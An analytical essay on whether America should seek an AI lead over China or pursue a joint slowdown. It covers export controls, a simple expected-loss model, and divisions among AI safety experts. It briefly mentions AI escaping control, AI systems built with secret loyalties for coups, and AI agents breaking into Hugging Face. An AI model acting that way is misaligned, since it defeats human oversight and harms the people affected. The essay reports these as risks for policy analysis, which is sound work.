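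Some Western critics of America's lead sympathize with China's complaint but don't trust its government. Bauschard accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, and he wants democracies to be strong enough to defend themselves. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He also asks why anyone should expect America to control an AI so powerful that no other kind of national strength matters.

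### What Chinese officials fear and what they might accept

The weekend Amodei's essay came out, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also published an essay about the dangers of AI. He feared that "hostile forces" would use AI against China's political system and ideology. He named Anthropic and OpenAI and warned that some countries and organisations could now find software weaknesses on a large scale and break into China's critical infrastructure. He also accused foreign spies of using AI to collect Chinese data.

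Chen and Amodei both worry about hacking, but Chen mainly fears American AI that does what Americans want. A longer American lead makes that danger worse. If Chinese leaders feared losing control of their own AI as much as they feared Anthropic's AI, they would care less about a lead and more about a common limit.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warned in NDTV that Washington "has to tread carefully" because Beijing can retaliate. China controls much of the supply of rare earths, which are metals used in missiles, drones and other high-tech products. American data centres also use many Chinese components. Chan doesn't expect chip controls to work perfectly. To stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, America would need some monitoring of data centres in several countries, and he thinks the result would be "a matter of degrees and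 effort".

Chan told a congressional committee in written testimony that Chinese AI companies lack money as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. If a lack of money is also holding China back, America might be able to offer to relax some chip controls without losing as much of its lead as supporters of the controls fear.

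Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai said that if America wants cooperation on AI, China would also like it to remove export controls and take Chinese companies off its blacklists. He thinks the two countries need to trust each other politically before they can discuss sensitive technical subjects. China may settle for less, since it has talked to America about AI without getting any of these things.

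Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a research and cultural organisation in New York, says the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other could cut off technology they depend on, and each wants to prevent it. For Beijing, she says, the obvious question is what cooperation on safety would look like while America restricts China's access to computing power.

### What the September summit agreed

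Xi visited Washington twelve days after Amodei published his essay. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauded the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents and for encouraging further cooperation. Axios reported that the two governments had also agreed to a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

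The summit shows that China will talk about AI safety while America controls chip exports to it, but not that China would accept limits on its AI under those conditions. A hotline doesn't restrict either country's AI or change their positions in the race, so Beijing could agree to one without accepting second place.

America's November rule on overseas data centres is a harder test of whether controls and modest cooperation can coexist. They probably can if China keeps using the hotline and sending senior officials to the dialogue despite the rule, but an agreement to slow down would require much more of China.

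### When a lead gives leverage

Some people who want America to keep its lead over China in AI think the lead will help it get an agreement. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work at or with the Institute for Progress, want to extend the lead partly to give America more leverage in negotiations (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). The legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks America must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress, to encourage a deal both countries can accept.

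Pressure only works as leverage if the other side can end it by agreeing. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose Chinese leaders judge each outcome on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Outcome for China | Value |
|---|---|
| No agreement and no chip controls | 50 |
| Agreement, and America lifts its controls | 45 |
| No agreement, and controls continue | 30 |
| Agreement, but controls continue | 25 |

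Without controls, China would refuse an agreement, because refusing is worth 50 to it and agreeing is worth 45. With controls, refusing is worth only 30, so China would agree if America promised to lift them, which would make agreeing worth 45. If the controls would continue after an agreement, agreeing would be worth only 25, and China would refuse.

Amodei seems to want the export controls to continue. In his November essay, he describes his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He has a serious reason, since China could break an agreement and quickly overtake America if it had millions of advanced chips. But if he would keep the controls whatever China did, he can't also count on them to persuade China to sign.

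America could try to get some cooperation while keeping some of its lead. It might, for example, sell chips only to Chinese data centres that accept inspection, and stop if the inspectors were shut out. In return for computing power, China would give America a way to detect cheating. Someone who wants the lead for military superiority would find this a hard concession, but it should be easier for someone who wants it only for safety, provided the inspections work.

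### When seeking a lead removes the reason to agree

Chinese leaders might also refuse a deal that lifts the controls, because they don't expect America to keep its promise. If AI helps to build better AI, the leading country may soon be so far ahead that it no longer needs the agreement, so its rival's best time to resist is before the gap grows.

Hostile language could make a deal harder too. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, argued in a letter to The Straits Times that the export controls Amodei favors may be sound but that stressing them gives up political room to negotiate. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* cites a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. Falcucci admits that the study did not cover leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union also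 negotiated the SALT arms control agreements while describing each other in harsher terms.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, have modelled when rivals would hold back. The New Indian Express describes one case in which the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the country behind sees a catastrophe as worse than it did before, rather than when it has fewer chips. Similarly, in the example above, if Chinese leaders became afraid enough of losing control of AI, carrying on without an agreement might be worth only 10 to them. They would then sign even if the controls continued.

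Showing Chinese scientists evidence of danger may be more useful than taking away their chips. The New Indian Express complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would reverse Amodei's order. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race. He would then proceed as slowly as possible without losing, and try to slow China down.

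A pause is a more convincing signal than a speech because a country that only wanted to dominate would be reluctant to give up several months of progress. It would also be less risky than it sounds if ChinaTalk's estimates are right, since a three-month pause would leave America three or four months ahead even if China continued at full speed. But the talks might take much longer than three months, and America's bargaining position would weaken as China caught up.

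Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead America has, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei is more optimistic about safety research, so he can treat an agreement as welcome but not essential. They could hold the same values and still recommend opposite first steps.

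### What would favour each reading

China's own restrictions on rare earth exports are some evidence that pressure can produce an agreement. Xi used them to push Trump to retreat from three-digit tariffs. Because China was willing to relax the restrictions, the two then reached a truce in which China guaranteed supplies and America reduced its tariffs.

The history of the AI talks gives less support to the idea that a bigger lead brings more cooperation. According to NDTV, America had a comfortable lead when it first held official talks on AI with China in May 2024. Those talks lapsed for two years, although Biden and Xi agreed that November to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi revived the dialogue when Chinese models were closer to American ones. But by then America also had a different president, AI had become visibly more dangerous, and China had learnt to use its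 rare earths as leverage. Daniel Remler, who took part in the 2024 talks, says leaders on both sides have to weigh AI against their other concerns, including the war in Iran.

Some future events would be more informative:

| If this happened | It would favour |
|---|---|
| China offered limits or inspections in return for fewer controls | The view that a lead gives leverage |
| China made better offers after the controls tightened | The view that a lead gives leverage |
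| China suspended the dialogue or the hotline over new controls | The view that seeking a lead removes the reason to agree |
| China offered limits after America paused or relaxed a control | The view that seeking a lead removes the reason to agree |
| China accepted limits after an accident with its own AI, while the controls stayed the same | Neither, because fear of AI would explain it better |

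Chinese officials' statements are poor evidence of whether the controls prevent cooperation, because a government that never meant to slow down could still blame them for its refusal. America could learn more by offering to relax one control in exchange for one limit that it could verify. If China rejected a fair offer, the controls probably weren't what was stopping it. If American supporters of a lead opposed even making the offer, they could hardly claim to want the lead to bargain with.

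## How much of the disagreement is about values?

An American expert who refuses to trade away the country's lead in AI may care too little about foreigners, or may expect China to cheat. A hypothetical example helps separate values from expectations.

Suppose America can either seek a lead over China in AI or agree with China that both will slow down. Either policy could end in catastrophe, where AI escapes control and kills everyone, or in authoritarian dominance, where China's government uses AI to control the world.

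| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of authoritarian dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking a lead | 20% | 5% |
| Joint slowdown | 10% | 25% |

Count catastrophe as a loss of 1, authoritarian dominance as a loss of *w*, and anything else as no loss. Someone who thinks dominance is half as bad as extinction sets *w* at 0.5. The expected losses are then:

- Seeking a lead: 0.20 + 0.05*w*
- Joint slowdown: 0.10 + 0.25*w*

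They are equal when

*w* = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.5

The numerator is the extra risk of catastrophe from seeking a lead, and the denominator is the extra risk of dominance from slowing down. The slowdown is better if *w* is below 0.5, and the lead is better if it is above.

### When facts decide and when values do

A treaty supporter who sets *w* at 0.4 and a supporter of chip controls who sets it at 0.8 could accept every probability in the table and still choose different policies. More research would help them agree only if it changed those probabilities.

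If new evidence raised the catastrophe risk of seeking a lead to 30%, the break-even point would move to 1. Anyone who thinks human extinction is worse than authoritarian dominance by the Chinese Communist Party would then prefer the slowdown.

| Catastrophe risk of seeking a lead | Break-even *w* | Treaty supporter (*w* = 0.4) | Chip-control supporter (*w* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.25 | Lead | Lead |
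| 20% | 0.5 | Slowdown | Lead |
| 30% | 1 | Slowdown | Slowdown |

Their different values lead them to disagree only when that risk is between 18% and 26%. Below 18% they both want the lead, and above 26% they both want the slowdown.

Experts' estimates of the danger vary by much more than eight percentage points. Hendrycks lowered his estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome by about 30 points over some years, and nothing suggests that he came to care about different people. The comparison is rough because his estimate covers the overall danger, while the example depends on the difference in danger between two policies. Still, it suggests that beliefs about AI explain more of the disagreement than values do.

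The further apart two experts' values are, the wider the range of risks over which they disagree. If one expert sets *w* at 0.1 and another at 1, they disagree whenever the catastrophe risk of seeking a lead is between 12% and 30%. Values can also influence estimates, since someone who dreads a Chinese victory may find it easier to believe that American researchers will solve the control problem in time.

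And *w* reflects more than values, because it depends partly on what life under the dominant government would be like and how long that government would last. Two people with the same values could set *w* at 0.1 and 0.9 if one expects the dictatorship to collapse within fifty years and the other expects it to last as long as humanity does.

### What loyalty to compatriots changes

Loyalty to compatriots makes little difference to how much people fear extinction, which would kill their compatriots too. It matters more for lesser catastrophes, because an accident could hit one country much harder than another.

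Loyalty has more effect on how people rank the outcomes in which humanity survives. An American who puts Americans first might rank American domination first, control shared among countries second, and Chinese domination last. A Chinese expert with the same loyalty to China might swap the first and the last. A Brazilian who puts Brazilians first would probably prefer shared control, because Brazil won't be the dominant country. People who count everyone equally can't rank these outcomes until they know how people would be treated under each.

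The example above did not show this because it counted a successful American lead as no loss. Suppose instead that such a lead ends in American domination, which the Brazilian counts as a loss of 0.1. Seeking a lead has a 75% chance of ending that way, so its expected loss rises by 0.075 and the break-even *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.875. If the loss is 0.2, the break-even is 1.25, and the Brazilian should prefer the slowdown even if Chinese domination would be as bad as extinction. A fairly small worry about American domination has a large effect because that is the most likely result of seeking a lead.

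An American cosmopolitan should use nearly the same figure as the Brazilian, since about 96% of people aren't American. Supporters of a democratic lead can object that a country can lead without dominating. In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "it's not right to take complete control anyway". He expects countries to negotiate over the world order after AI, and he wants liberal democracies to have more bargaining power in those negotiations.

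Shared control could also be bad for many people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warns that even if no country could conquer the others, the world might split into autocratic spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government using AI to repress its own population. Anyone who gives Chinese people equal weight should count that harm against a slowdown, but only to the extent that an American lead would prevent it. Patel doubts that it would, suggesting that North Korea's government could stay in power even with much worse AI than everyone else.

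### Would Chinese control be worse than American control?

Tomás B. (2025) asked in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* whether anyone had justified the belief that AGI would be better in the hands of the US government (USG) than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each. The question assumes that a government could control AGI.

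The usual answer is accountability. Commenters replied to Tomás B. that America has stronger checks on reckless projects and power grabs. They also thought the world would be less likely to hear about a dangerous accident in China, citing the suppression of information about COVID's origins. Another commenter responded that leading AI companies publish little wherever they are.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some support to the case for America. Fortune reported that a judge called on both sides in March 2026 to explain their conflict over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. It is hard to imagine a Chinese court asking the same of the Chinese army. But Anthropic is an American company, and a foreigner harmed by American AI might find it much harder to get a hearing.

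Democracies can also change course. If AI put millions of Americans out of work, they could elect a government that shared the proceeds more widely, perhaps within four years. A commenter on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a forum post that favours an American lead, pointed out that the worldview of China's leaders also changed massively several times in the last century. But ordinary Chinese people couldn't vote for those changes, and a government with powerful AI might be able to prevent the next one.

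The same could happen in America. A president who controlled AI could make their own rule permanent, because voters can't remove a president who no longer needs their support. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026) complained that people imagine "democracy" controlling American AI, when whoever was in power at the time would control it.

The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Military and government leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so they wouldn't need to win supporters for a coup. The head of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems that others then use, such as military robots.

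Permanent dictatorship is a danger under either the American or the Chinese government, though probably a greater one under China's. An American president would first have to overcome the courts, Congress and the electorate. China's leaders already rule without competitive elections and would only need AI to help them stay in power. But if AI made the American safeguards easy to get around, much of the case for preferring American control would disappear.

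### The party's fear of losing power

A surprising argument for China is that its ruling party's obsession with holding on to power, which people dislike, gives it an excellent reason to stop an AI that nobody controls. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* makes this argument, taking the idea from an interview with Victor Shih, a specialist on Chinese politics. China has already put other goals ahead of winning the race, by refusing Nvidia's H200 chips and publicising court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI.

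This evidence is weaker than it looks, because China may have refused the chips to build up its own chip industry. Even leaders who want to stop a dangerous AI can't do so if nobody tells them about it. The author mentions Chernobyl and expects officials in such a system to ignore problems or patch them over, since nobody wants to be labelled a troublemaker. A worried Chinese engineer would have to warn the party in private and hope that the right person listened, while an American could go to the newspapers.

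*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues the opposite, because far fewer people in China study how to prevent an AI takeover. It adds that because America is ahead now, any Chinese lead would probably be narrow, so both countries would be racing recklessly.

### How each government might treat people

One commenter on Tomás B.'s question expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally. The commenter wrote that American productivity has grown for fifty years while working-class wages have stagnated. Another replied that Xi campaigns against inequality but also opposes what he calls "welfarism". Mowshowitz's worry that governments will stop needing people's work applies even more to China, where people can't vote the government out.

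China's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang is the most serious evidence against trusting its government with more power. But a Brazilian might ask how each country treats foreigners, and America's record on that is much less flattering. Robinson made this point in Current Affairs, and *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* adds that the White House already uses AI in wars that the author considers illegal. The post also cites a Gallup poll in which both countries had negative net approval worldwide.

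Fear of the CCP isn't just American partiality, however. In the forum post *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, a Chinese national who works in machine learning and is active among dissidents abroad fears that AGI could become "the most powerful governing tool humanity has seen yet". China's Zero-COVID policy was an early example of such control, with the government tracking people's locations and an app telling them what they could and couldn't do.

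*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* objects to Chinese control for a different reason. The author worries most that a government without pluralism would stop making moral progress and so miss most of the good the future could hold. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal, so the author blames the system of government rather than Chinese values. The post tentatively concludes that most people might live fairly well under a CCP with superintelligence. Leaders who couldn't be overthrown might even tolerate more dissent, though the author concedes that entrenched regimes have rarely relaxed their control. The author prefers an American lead, but wonders whether that is because they have many American friends, though they aren't American themselves.

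This reasoning can make *w* large even if nobody suffers much. Suppose a CCP-led future were as good as life today but only a tenth as good as the best possible future. Someone who compares it with the best possible future counts a loss of 0.9, while someone who compares it with the present counts no loss. They disagree about values, but not about whether to be loyal to humanity or to a nation.

General claims about which culture has better values deserve suspicion. One commenter on the post slightly preferred a Chinese-led future, partly because they thought belief in eternal punishment was more prominent in the West. A researcher replied with an online survey in which roughly 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme eternal punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable, but the result shows that intuitions about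 a whole country can easily be wrong.

American control of AGI looks better than Chinese control, mainly because Americans have more chances to correct a mistake before it becomes permanent. The advantage is smaller for foreigners, and it could vanish after a coup. It is also a weaker argument for an American lead than many supporters assume. As a commenter told Tomás B., the choice is usually between China getting AGI 6 to 12 months after America and getting it 3 to 6 months after, and rarely between AGI in America and AGI in China. Someone can be sure that American control would be better and still think those extra months aren't worth a higher risk of extinction.

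### Questions that would reveal a difference in values

One test is to ask an American expert whether they would accept a safer world led by a rival. A refusal doesn't show that the expert is a nationalist, or even that they think Chinese domination is nearly as bad as extinction. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if America leads and 5% if China leads, and that a Chinese lead which avoids catastrophe always ends in Chinese domination. If catastrophe counts as a loss of 1 and Chinese domination as a loss of *w*, the expected loss is 0.20 under an American lead and 0.05 + 0.95*w* under a Chinese one, so anyone who sets *w* above about 0.16 should refuse.

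We learn more if we keep raising the risk under American leadership until the expert changes their mind. Someone who switches at 50% sets *w* at about 0.47. Someone who would never switch, even if American leadership made extinction certain, thinks Chinese domination is at least as bad as extinction.

The next step is to replace China with a democratic rival, such as the European Union. An American who refused a safer world led by the EU would either doubt that Europe could manage it or want America in charge for its own sake. Amodei told Patel that a coalition of democracies would be better than one country setting the rules, though he thought it needed more cooperation than countries currently want. That fits loyalty to democracy, but it would be stronger evidence if he said which American powers he would hand over to the coalition.

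Another test is whether an expert would give up the national lead if safety were verified, but the result depends on what inspectors verify. If inspections cut only the slowdown's risk of catastrophe, to 5%, the break-even *w* in the original example rises to 0.75, and the supporter of chip controls with a *w* of 0.8 still has a reason to want the lead. If inspections also cut the risk of authoritarian dominance to 5%, the slowdown is better at every value of *w*. An expert who still insisted on leading would have to want something the example leaves out, such as American power or prosperity.

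Anthropic says the lead it wants would help it engage with Chinese experts on safety, but we can't tell from this whether the company would give up the lead if those talks succeeded. Amodei's answers to Patel suggest that verified safety alone wouldn't satisfy him, because he also fears what governments will do to their own people. He would like data centres in Africa, as long as China doesn't own them.

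Patel questioned withholding chips from China. He thinks engaging with China in the 1970s and 1980s was right because it left over a billion people much better off, even though the government stayed authoritarian. Amodei replied that powerful AI will make growth easy, while political freedom will remain hard to achieve. An interviewer could usefully ask Amodei whether he would lift the controls if they made Chinese people poorer without making them freer or anyone else safer. He should say yes if he only wants to protect people from dictatorship.

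Cosmopolitans should have their impartiality tested too. Suppose China were so likely to cheat that a joint slowdown carried a 20% risk of catastrophe, the same as seeking a lead, and the slowdown still carried its 25% risk of authoritarian dominance. Anyone who thought authoritarian dominance was at all bad, and had no objection to America being in charge, should then prefer the lead. A treaty supporter who still rejected it might be counting the harm that American domination would do to foreigners, which is a fair cosmopolitan reason. But if they would accept the same lead from any country except America, they aren't impartial either.

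## Has the expert network split?

Hundreds of AI experts have signed public statements about the dangers of AI. Signatures are a cruder test of loyalty than hypothetical questions, but they show which positions people will support publicly. Three statements, from 2023, 2025 and 2026, had different signatories, and some experts think the differences show that the network has split.

### Three statements

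DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, the day it came out. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and mentions pandemics and nuclear war as comparable risks. Bengio, Russell and Hendrycks signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped convene the first IDAIS meeting, and the chief of research at the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence also signed.

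Someone who cared only about Americans could sign the extinction statement, even though "global priority" sounds cosmopolitan, and signing didn't commit anyone to a policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* included a call for "global action" and pointed to past cooperation on nuclear war, but the signatories signed only the statement.

On 22 October 2025 Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Anyone can sign it, and more than 71,000 people have.

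*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), a page on the institute's website, names Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton among the scientists who signed. It also names Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a well-known nationalist. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao, both of Tsinghua University.

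The signatories don't all read the statement the same way. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory described it in Asia Times as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement also doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition. One supporter compared it with the voluntary moratorium on some genetic research that biologists agreed to in 1975, which needed no law or treaty.

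*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by employees of leading AI companies, came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories write that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to "support an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

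The letter asks a national government to start an international project, so people who put humanity first and people who put America first can both support it. Most signatories work for American companies and would naturally turn to Washington for help, whatever their loyalties.

### What a missing signature can show

In the forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) says he personally invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the superintelligence statement, and none did.

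| | 2023 extinction statement | 2025 superintelligence statement | 2026 pacing letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Signed | Signed | Not eligible |
| Dario Amodei | Signed | Declined | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Signed | Declined | Not on the first day's list |

Some absences from the pacing letter mean very little. Bengio, Russell and Zhang couldn't sign it because they don't work for leading AI companies. Altman's name is missing from the first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), but OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Hassabis wasn't on that list either, but a Google researcher who signed said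 Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

People also refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Tegmark says he heard from someone at a top AI company who would have signed the 2025 statement if he hadn't feared for his career. An OpenAI employee replied that colleagues who signed wouldn't suffer for it, but declined to sign because the employee thought nobody had defined superintelligence well enough to prohibit it, and that a prohibition would drive development into secrecy.

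Another person who replied to Tegmark had signed the 2023 statement and would happily have signed the 2025 one if it had asked only for scientific consensus. They objected to making such an important decision depend on public support, because the public had once opposed smallpox vaccines, seat belts and unleaded petrol. Their objection was about how far to trust public opinion and didn't depend on which country they cared about most.

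Amodei's refusal is more informative because he was personally invited and signed the other two statements. It fits his view that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. But he also had a commercial reason to refuse, because the prohibition would have prevented his company from building the most powerful AI it could. His signature on the pacing letter shows he was willing to prepare for a slowdown, at least if other companies and countries slowed down too.

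The number of signatures is also a poor measure of support. The first day's list had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous, and Willison (2026) reports that the total had reached 1,324 by early August. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatories at each company with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
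|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google percentage is probably too high, because the signatories include people from its cloud business and Google as a whole has far more than 10,000 employees. We also can't tell how many people at each company saw the letter and chose not to sign. But employees of Anthropic, the company that argues hardest for a democratic lead, made up nearly half of the first day's signatories. Wanting to stay ahead of China evidently doesn't stop people from supporting an international effort to control the pace of AI.

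### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark thinks the 2025 statement separates two camps that the 2023 statement had brought together. Camp A would "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so they want their own company or country to build it first. Camp B opposes any race because it could lead to uncontrollable AI, dictatorship or human extinction.

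Tegmark says the camps also tend to support different policies. The people who would race prefer voluntary commitments by companies, while opponents of a race want binding standards like those for medicines. Amodei fitted the first description better in 2025 than he does now, because he has since supported binding regulation and signed the pacing letter. He still wants to stay ahead of China, so he hasn't simply changed camps.

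One critic who replied to Tegmark feared that naming the camps would make them more real and leave less room for nuanced views. The critic also objected that Tegmark's division overlooked the difference between never building superintelligence and waiting until it is safe. Others answered that this difference could be settled later, because both groups want the same thing now. One campaigner gave the example of PauseAI, which wants a pause, and Stop AI, which wants to end development permanently. PauseAI considers the two groups to be on the same team for now.

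Another reply proposed a third group, people so unsure whether anyone can make superintelligence safe or stop the race that they want both efforts to have enough resources. A sceptic called this group fake and guessed that almost nobody deserved funding as a sincere member of it. The sceptic thought most people who claimed to support both efforts really supported racing. Someone else doubted that even a majority did.

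Another commenter's account of changing their mind makes the third group more believable. They had once wanted to build superintelligence before someone evil did, but gave up that view after realising how hard it would be to make it safe, with no sign that they had come to care about different people. They helped with the campaign against racing but expected it to fail, so they also kept working on ways to make AI safer for whoever did race.

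The best defence of naming the camps came from a commenter who said Tegmark was breaking up a misleading alliance. If one policy would kill everyone and another wouldn't, the commenter argued, treating their supporters as a single movement hides the choice that matters most. This is reasonable, but it also makes accurate categories more important, because people who think the other camp's policy will kill everyone have little reason to listen to an ally they mistake for one of its members.

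The pacing letter might be another misleading alliance. In a critique that Mowshowitz reprinted, Nate Soares of MIRI objected, among other things, that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean problems like the Hugging Face break-in, while many signatories meant AI replacing humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people prepare for a slowdown without first agreeing on how bad the danger was. Their agreement to prepare may not last once governments have the tools for a slowdown and have to decide whether to use them.

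### Why the camps do not match the loyalties

Tegmark says people in Camp A want their "in-group" to build superintelligence first, which makes his division sound like one between nationalists and people who care about humanity. But people with either loyalty can join either camp:

| | Would race | Would not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Puts humanity first** | Expects a dictator to dominate the world if democracies hold back | Expects nobody to be able to control superintelligence |
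| **Puts their own country first** | Expects a rival to dominate their country if it holds back | Expects an uncontrolled AI to kill their compatriots too |

Bannon, a nationalist, and Bengio, who speaks for humanity as a whole, both signed the statement against superintelligence. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, also signed it and called advanced AI "a common challenge for all of humanity". Tegmark's 2024 plan relied on the United States and China adopting safety standards out of self-interest. His two camps therefore differ mainly in what they expect an AI race to lead to.

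Another forum post, *Are you here to win or the win the race?*, comes closer to dividing people by loyalty. It describes one group that wants to slow AI down and is fairly optimistic about international cooperation, and another that wants to develop safe AI while beating China. It places the Future of Life Institute in the first group and suggests that the second may include Open Philanthropy and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank.

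The author now has less trust in people who focus on beating China and wonders whether it is wise to cooperate with them. This is some evidence of a rift, but it is one person's opinion, and the author is tentative about which organisations belong on each side. The author acknowledges that supporters of an American lead think it will give more time for safety, so some of them may want to protect the same people the author wants to protect.

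The comments on the pacing letter are more useful for studying loyalty because people with different priorities explained why they signed the same text. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that "the United States should maintain its edge in AI" and shouldn't slow down while its competitors continue. Michael Thiessen of Google said China had shown a desire to collaborate on safety, and he wanted to work with it "to ensure the future remains human". Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who described himself as a foreign national, thought an American-backed effort was vital for "the liberties of the free world" and for everyone's prosperity.

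Moore and Thiessen could work together on tools for checking whether a country has slowed down. Moore wants any slowdown to be international and enforceable, which those tools might make possible. If China refused to take part, Moore would presumably want America to keep going, but Thiessen might not. Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, so we can't use the comments to estimate how many people hold each view.

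Amodei expressed both concerns, so his recommendations would fall on both sides of any split in the network. According to Willison, shortly before the letter came out, Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than America's and called for a crackdown on distillation. He then signed the letter, which asked America to support an international effort.

### What surveys can and cannot show

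People who sign letters and write forum comments are unusually willing to speak up. A good survey would also reach people who keep quiet, but it would have to ask policy experts the right questions.

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues covered machine-learning researchers instead. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen organisations, imagining each in a position to shape advanced AI. The ratings measured trust in the organisation to act "in the best interests of the public", from 0 for no trust to 3 for a great deal. Non-governmental scientific associations and international research organisations scored highest, with averages above 2. Respondents had low trust in the military, unlike the American public, which had rated the US military among the most trustworthy institutions.

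The survey also asked whether the respondents would support or oppose other researchers working on military AI in the country where the respondents worked or studied. The answers depended heavily on what the AI was for:

| Purpose of the AI | Strongly opposed |
|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% |
| Military logistics | 6% |

On average, the researchers slightly supported work on military logistics, so most of them weren't refusing all help to their country's armed forces. They objected mainly to machines that could kill people on their own. A patriot could share that objection and could also distrust the generals in charge.

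Zhang and colleagues note that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and that 91% of respondents were men. The survey answers are useful as history, but they can't show how today's policy experts divide over export controls or a treaty with China.

More recently, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff of the two companies supported limits on military AI after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. They accused the government of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The letter shows that employees at rival companies can cooperate against their own government's demands, but it isn't evidence of what most employees think, let alone most policy experts.

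To separate values from causal beliefs, a survey could give every expert the same estimates of how likely catastrophe and Chinese dominance are under each policy, and ask which policy they prefer. It could then ask for their own estimates. If experts agreed when given the same estimates but disagreed when using their own, the split would be mostly about facts. Researchers would also need to ask about specific measures, such as whether to relax chip controls in return for inspections, because general questions about trust in the United Nations or the military can be interpreted in too many ways.

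### Ties between the camps

AI safety has web forums, career advisers, forecasting projects and prize competitions. These give newcomers shared ideas and contacts, whatever they later decide about China. The discussion of Tegmark's post is one example of contact between the camps. An OpenAI employee, campaigners for a pause and someone who leaned towards Camp A all took part.

Experts with different priorities also write together, as they did in the Carnegie study of technical cooperation. Organisations with different strategies sometimes support each other's work. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety described the 2025 superintelligence statement as building on its own 2023 statement, months after he had published a strategy based on deterrence and American competitiveness.

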